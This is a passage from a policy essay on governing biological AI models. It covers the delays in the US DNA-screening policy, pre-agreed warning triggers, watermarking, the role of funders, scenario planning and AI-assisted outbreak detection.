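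Market access has even less influence over a university group that gives its model away, since the group has no sales to lose. The websites that distribute models are a more promising target. Goldsmith notes that open-source developers mostly gather on centralised platforms and exchange models on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Regulators in a large market could require such platforms to hold back high-risk biological models until someone had evaluated them. Determined people could still share copies elsewhere, but fewer people would come across them by chance.

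A small agreement looks more achievable than a universal one for models that market rules miss. Lewis thinks each additional participant makes a deal harder to reach, and in the 2024 count, authors in four countries took part in 83% of the publications. If the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany all required an evaluation before anyone published the weights of a high-risk biological model, they would cover most of the field as it stood then. They could recognise each other's evaluations, so that a joint project would need only one. Other countries should be able to join and see the results, because they would share the consequences of a mistake.

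## Whether governance can keep pace

Even a four-country agreement on evaluations would take time to negotiate, and developers would keep releasing models in the meantime. Three delays determine whether rules can keep up. The noticing lag is the time between a model gaining a dangerous ability and a responsible person finding out. The agreement lag runs from then until a government, company or funder adopts a rule. The enforcement lag runs from the rule's adoption until people have to obey it.

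The delays have different causes, so a remedy for one may not shorten the others. For example, better tests of AI models would shorten the noticing lag but would not speed up a policy that is waiting for a signature.

### From an order to a working rule

The US policy on DNA screening shows how long each stage can take. The White House order of 5 May 2025 gave officials 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the existing framework. They issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, and NTI reports that it will be in full force in October 2027, about 29 months after the order.

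Policy has been slow even though the need for screening was identified early. According to Epstein and colleagues, a federal advisory board recommended in December 2006 that research money be tied to the use of DNA suppliers that screen, nearly 21 years before the new policy takes full effect. The 2024 framework adopted the idea with a start date of 26 April 2025, but the May order withdrew it nine days after that date.

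The 29 months come to about 889 days. Officials had 90 days to write the policy but took 459 days longer, and the phase-in takes another 340. If they had met the deadline and kept the same phase-in, the policy would have been in full force in July 2026. The missed deadline, which neither biology nor AI made inevitable, accounts for slightly more than half of the total delay.

Staff cuts may have contributed to the delay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity by the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Former officials said that at times after Donald Trump's return, nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Several agencies had to agree on the policy and needed someone to coordinate them, though this doesn't prove that the cuts caused the delay.

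Biological AI kept improving while the policy was overdue:

| Date | DNA screening policy | Biological AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | White House orders a replacement within 90 days | Evo 2 is already public |
| September 2025 | One month overdue | King and colleagues report working AI-generated phage genomes |
| June 2026 | Ten months overdue | GPT-5.6 Sol outscores human experts on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests |
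| August 2026 | One year overdue | Anthropic reports that Claude models designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets |
| November 2026 | NSTM-6 issued | OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes by reasoning and writing code |
| October 2027 | Full force | Unknown |

None of these advances made the policy obsolete. A provider can screen an order regardless of which model produced the design, so the rule was at least as useful in November 2026 as it would have been a year earlier. Because of the delay, no federal screening requirement applied in the meantime, although many large providers screened voluntarily. Epstein and colleagues also found that researchers were unsure whether the government's 2023 guidance still applied.

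### The pessimist's argument

The case that governance cannot keep pace usually goes like this:

1. AI capabilities advance within months.
2. Rules take years.
3. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
4. Rules will therefore arrive too late.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the US biosecurity system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat.

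The first premise holds for work done on a computer, as the table suggests. NTI's spring 2026 review of the field similarly found that capabilities were accelerating. The premise is much less certain for laboratory abilities, which matter most, because progress there is harder to measure and may be slower. By September 2026 nobody had published an AI-designed human pathogen comparable to the phages, and the best trial of novices in a laboratory still dated from the summer of 2025.

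The second premise is true of legislation. Hopkins counts three federal actions on DNA screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. But the 18 include letters, reports and bills that never passed, and none is an act of Congress. The European Union may do somewhat better, since Hopkins expects it to adopt its Biotech Act in 2027, about two years after the Commission proposed it.

Agencies can move much faster when they already have the power to act. After the May 2025 order, the NIH took 44 days to tell research institutions to search their projects for "dangerous gain-of-function" work, and gave them until 30 June to finish (Elliott, 2025). In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped access to two Anthropic models with a single letter. Creating a new power takes years, which is a good reason to create it before an emergency.

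The third premise is true, but it leaves out hosted models, which a company can still restrict or withdraw. Defenders also have copies of open-weight models, so they can study what the models produce and update their screening software to match. But other people can train these models further, so an attacker may use a different version from the one defenders tested.

Pessimists must also assume that a rule is useless unless it comes before the model it is meant to control. This is usually false, because a rule that misses one model can still cover the next. It would be true if a single public model were enough to let many people cause a pandemic. No known model is enough, but a future one might be, so the pessimists' argument is strongest as a case for testing models before their weights are released.

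### Controls that need not track each model

Many controls don't depend on which AI model someone used. A DNA provider can verify a customer's identity without knowing anything about AI. A laboratory can require two people to approve a dangerous experiment, whether the idea came from a chatbot or a textbook. These rules may need revision as laboratory technology changes, but not every time a company releases a model.

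CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that screening based on lists of known sequences will probably fail over time to detect AI-generated agents. Hopkins likewise thinks that list-based policies may quickly become obsolete. To improve screening, CSIS proposes a standard system that uses AI, while Hopkins favours standards based on a sequence's function rather than its resemblance to known sequences.

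Standards based on function are the right aim, but scientists have to be able to predict function first. A 2010 National Academies study, cited by Epstein and colleagues, found that nobody could predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Prediction has improved since then but is still unreliable for unfamiliar sequences.

Automated laboratories weaken a different safeguard, which is that a technician or colleague may notice when an experiment looks wrong. If software plans the work and robots carry it out, fewer people can notice. The operator can restore some of this protection by reviewing projects and checking customers, but may not do so unless required. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) argues more generally that those who oversee DNA synthesis and exports lack the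 information and enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall.

Gaps in screening coverage are an older and probably more urgent problem. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers worldwide have a screening system that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on the provider and the country than on the danger the order poses.

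Institutions also need time to put a rule into practice. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* notes that few have their own screening systems or trained biosecurity reviewers. Few could assess the risk of all the DNA samples in their freezers, which may number in the tens of thousands. A government could shorten this part of the delay by paying for training and shared software while it negotiates the rule.

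The reply is therefore only partly right. Controls on materials and people don't have to keep up with every model, but they do have to keep up with changes in design and automation. Those changes are slower, so governments have a better chance of keeping up with them.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials can reach agreement faster by deciding beforehand what they will do if a particular warning sign appears. Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, gives an example from 2023. Bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If the virus was spreading between people, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

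Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between humans. They worked with health officials to compare records from nearby emergency rooms with those of earlier years and found no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised waiting. The trigger prevented a false alarm, and it would have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

In Panjabi's view, nothing similar exists for AI and biology. On 6 October 2026, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. But the accord is voluntary, and companies still largely decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi agrees with Bill Gates that AI crossed an important threshold this year in its ability to help with an attack, and says this prompted no response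 because nobody had decided what the response should be.

Panjabi proposes three warning signs and a response to each:

- If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement, independent evaluators should test models before release.
- If someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA provider, or runs one through an automated laboratory, design tools should carry watermarks and other means of tracing their output.
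- If there is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, governments should expand screening at DNA providers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers.

The general approach is sound, but in the first two pairs, the response is needed to detect the warning sign. Independent testing is one of the main ways to find out whether AI is replacing expert judgement, and a provider may be unable to tell that a sequence came from an AI model unless the design tool has already marked it. Governments should therefore put both responses in place now.

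The bird flu trigger worked because hospitals were already collecting the data. A comparable trigger for novices would involve repeating the 2025 laboratory trial every year with current models and agreeing in advance what difference between the groups would prompt new rules. Phrases such as "greatly reduced" leave too much room for argument once the result is known. If the trial found the agreed difference, a named official should have to respond by a fixed date.

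Watermarking, at least, has reached the proof-of-concept stage. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind method that marks AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. Like the audit logs Berke and colleagues propose, it would help only with tools whose developers chose to use it.

### Scheduled reviews and technical standards

Scheduled reviews are supposed to stop rules from going out of date unnoticed, but their record is poor. When the US health department issued its first guidance on DNA screening in 2010, it promised to review it regularly. Epstein and colleagues found no concerted effort to do so until 2018, and that attempt lapsed. Officials started again in August 2020, published a draft in April 2022 and finished in October 2023, 13 years after the original.

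The four-year review cycle in NSTM-6 is slow for AI. On that schedule, a policy written in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would only now be due for its first review. Whatever the interval, a review needs someone responsible for it and a consequence for missing the date, such as a public explanation to Congress, both of which the 2010 promise lacked.

Technical standards allow updates to the details without reopening the whole policy. NSTM-6 leaves the list of dangerous sequences to NIST, so the agency can respond to a new design technique without another White House memorandum. This is probably the policy's best feature for keeping pace with AI.

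Whether governance can keep pace depends on NIST completing the technical work it is assigned. In the last attempt, in October 2023, the White House asked NIST for technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security for a way to stress-test screening. Neither agency had produced them when the next administration cancelled the order 15 months later, according to Epstein and colleagues. NIST has had more success supporting the development of an international standard for DNA synthesis, published in 2024, which includes screening. Hopkins also reports encouraging results from its efforts to measure what screening software can detect.

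### Funders who act first

A funder can attach a condition to its grants without waiting for a legislature. When the NIH did this in June 2025, institutions had to respond quickly because the agency could suspend their funding. The drawback was that they had to respond long before the government had finished the detailed policy. That policy was due 120 days after the May order, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it arrived more than ten months late.

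Private funders, by contrast, cannot force DNA providers that don't want their money to screen orders. Sentinel Bio set its 2030 goals for DNA screening while Congress was still considering the matter, and it can pay for research and software that help providers meet them. This work still shortens the enforcement lag, because providers could obey a future law more easily if cheap, tested screening tools already existed.

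Funders may also be the only ones to act for some time. AI and DNA companies both supported the June appeal to Congress, but when Panjabi wrote in October, the Senate bill had not moved since January.

### Planning for several futures

Governments can also prepare for more than one way AI might develop. RAND Europe and NTI explored this at their Paris workshop on 11 February 2025. According to RAND, participants supported "if–then" rules based on measurable indicators and made eight other proposals, including scenario planning, common international safety standards, better tools for measuring risk, and flexible coalitions of countries willing to go first.

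Scenarios and indicators work best together. In one future, only a few companies can build models that design dangerous organisms, and all of them keep the weights private. In another, many small groups publish models of similar ability. Restricting access through an API would reduce the risk a lot in the first future and very little in the second, while DNA screening would help in both. A government that can't tell which future is coming should start with measures that help in both, and track indicators such as how far open-weight models lag behind the best private ones.

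The study has so far produced recommendations rather than rules. RAND published the results on 24 September 2025, more than seven months after the workshop.

A later set of exercises shows why officials may disagree even when they face the same events. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic while states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. Participants recommended different policies depending on whether they thought AI had transformed the threat or merely added to it, and whether they thought it more useful to restrict models or to concentrate on particular attackers.

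### Using AI to speed up defence

Participants in the RAND exercises gave the highest priority to detecting outbreaks earlier. Unlike rules on AI models, this kind of defence works whatever the source of the outbreak.

*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to how AI can improve biosecurity as to how AI threatens it, and that today's methods still rest on foundations laid nearly two decades ago. Its author, Edward You, moved to FBI headquarters in 2008 and worked on the first federal guidance for DNA screening.

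The group that wrote the 2010 guidance wanted to know what people were ordering and what they intended to do with it. In You's view, the group did well on the first question, by identifying dangerous sequences, and much less well on the second, which required understanding human behaviour. With hindsight, You would have invited more people who knew about logistics and the relationships between customers and suppliers.

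AI could plausibly help with the neglected question by comparing an order with the customer's stated research and earlier purchases, then explaining to a human reviewer what seemed out of place. Feldman and colleagues propose a similar comparison for users of design tools.

Early detection may offer a larger gain. The Belfer Center argues that health systems often recognise a threat only after it has begun to spread, and that AI combined with sewage monitoring, air sampling and genetic sequencing could shorten the time before a coordinated response. Small improvements matter because outbreaks grow exponentially. In a hypothetical outbreak where cases double every four days, detection 12 days sooner would come three doublings earlier, when the outbreak is one-eighth the size.

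Defence has its own bottlenecks. Even a vaccine designed quickly has to go through trials and be manufactured, while an attacker needs neither trials nor regulatory approval. Monitoring also has to be in place before an outbreak, and the equipment has to be bought with public money. AI speeds up the analysis, but governments still need time to agree on the budget, as they do with any other policy.

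Investment in defence is easier to agree on than restrictions, since it takes nothing away from scientists and also protects against natural pandemics. But safeguards on AI models can block people who are building defences, which is a good reason to give those people priority in managed access programmes.

### Rules made in haste

A rule made quickly can do harm if it covers the wrong things. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Epstein and colleagues explain that the law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious crime. Two years later the government's advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

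More recently, the executive order of May 2025 told agencies to pause or end funding for research that met its definition of dangerous until new safeguards were ready. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the order's plans for stronger DNA screening but warned that other parts endangered research that protects Americans from biological threats. The safeguards were so late that a pause that might have lasted a few months could last more than a year.

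A rule on AI models could easily have similar flaws. Companies would organise their work around a compute threshold even if it proved a poor guide to danger. The Belfer Center argues that regulation endangers national security if it is so strict that it slows medicine and AI research, or so weak that it allows catastrophic misuse.

Some delay can improve a rule. The White House's April 2024 draft of its DNA screening framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism or toxin. After hearing from scientists and companies, the White House narrowed the final version in September to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Many researchers probably avoided pointless checks as a result, though the narrower definition also relies more heavily on what scientists already know.

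When a danger must be addressed in less than five months, a temporary rule is safer than a permanent one written just as quickly. The temporary restrictions on models that Conner suggests would suit such a case if each ended automatically unless the agency justified an extension. They would let the agency act while the weights were still private, though the developer would lose some time if the agency was wrong about the danger.
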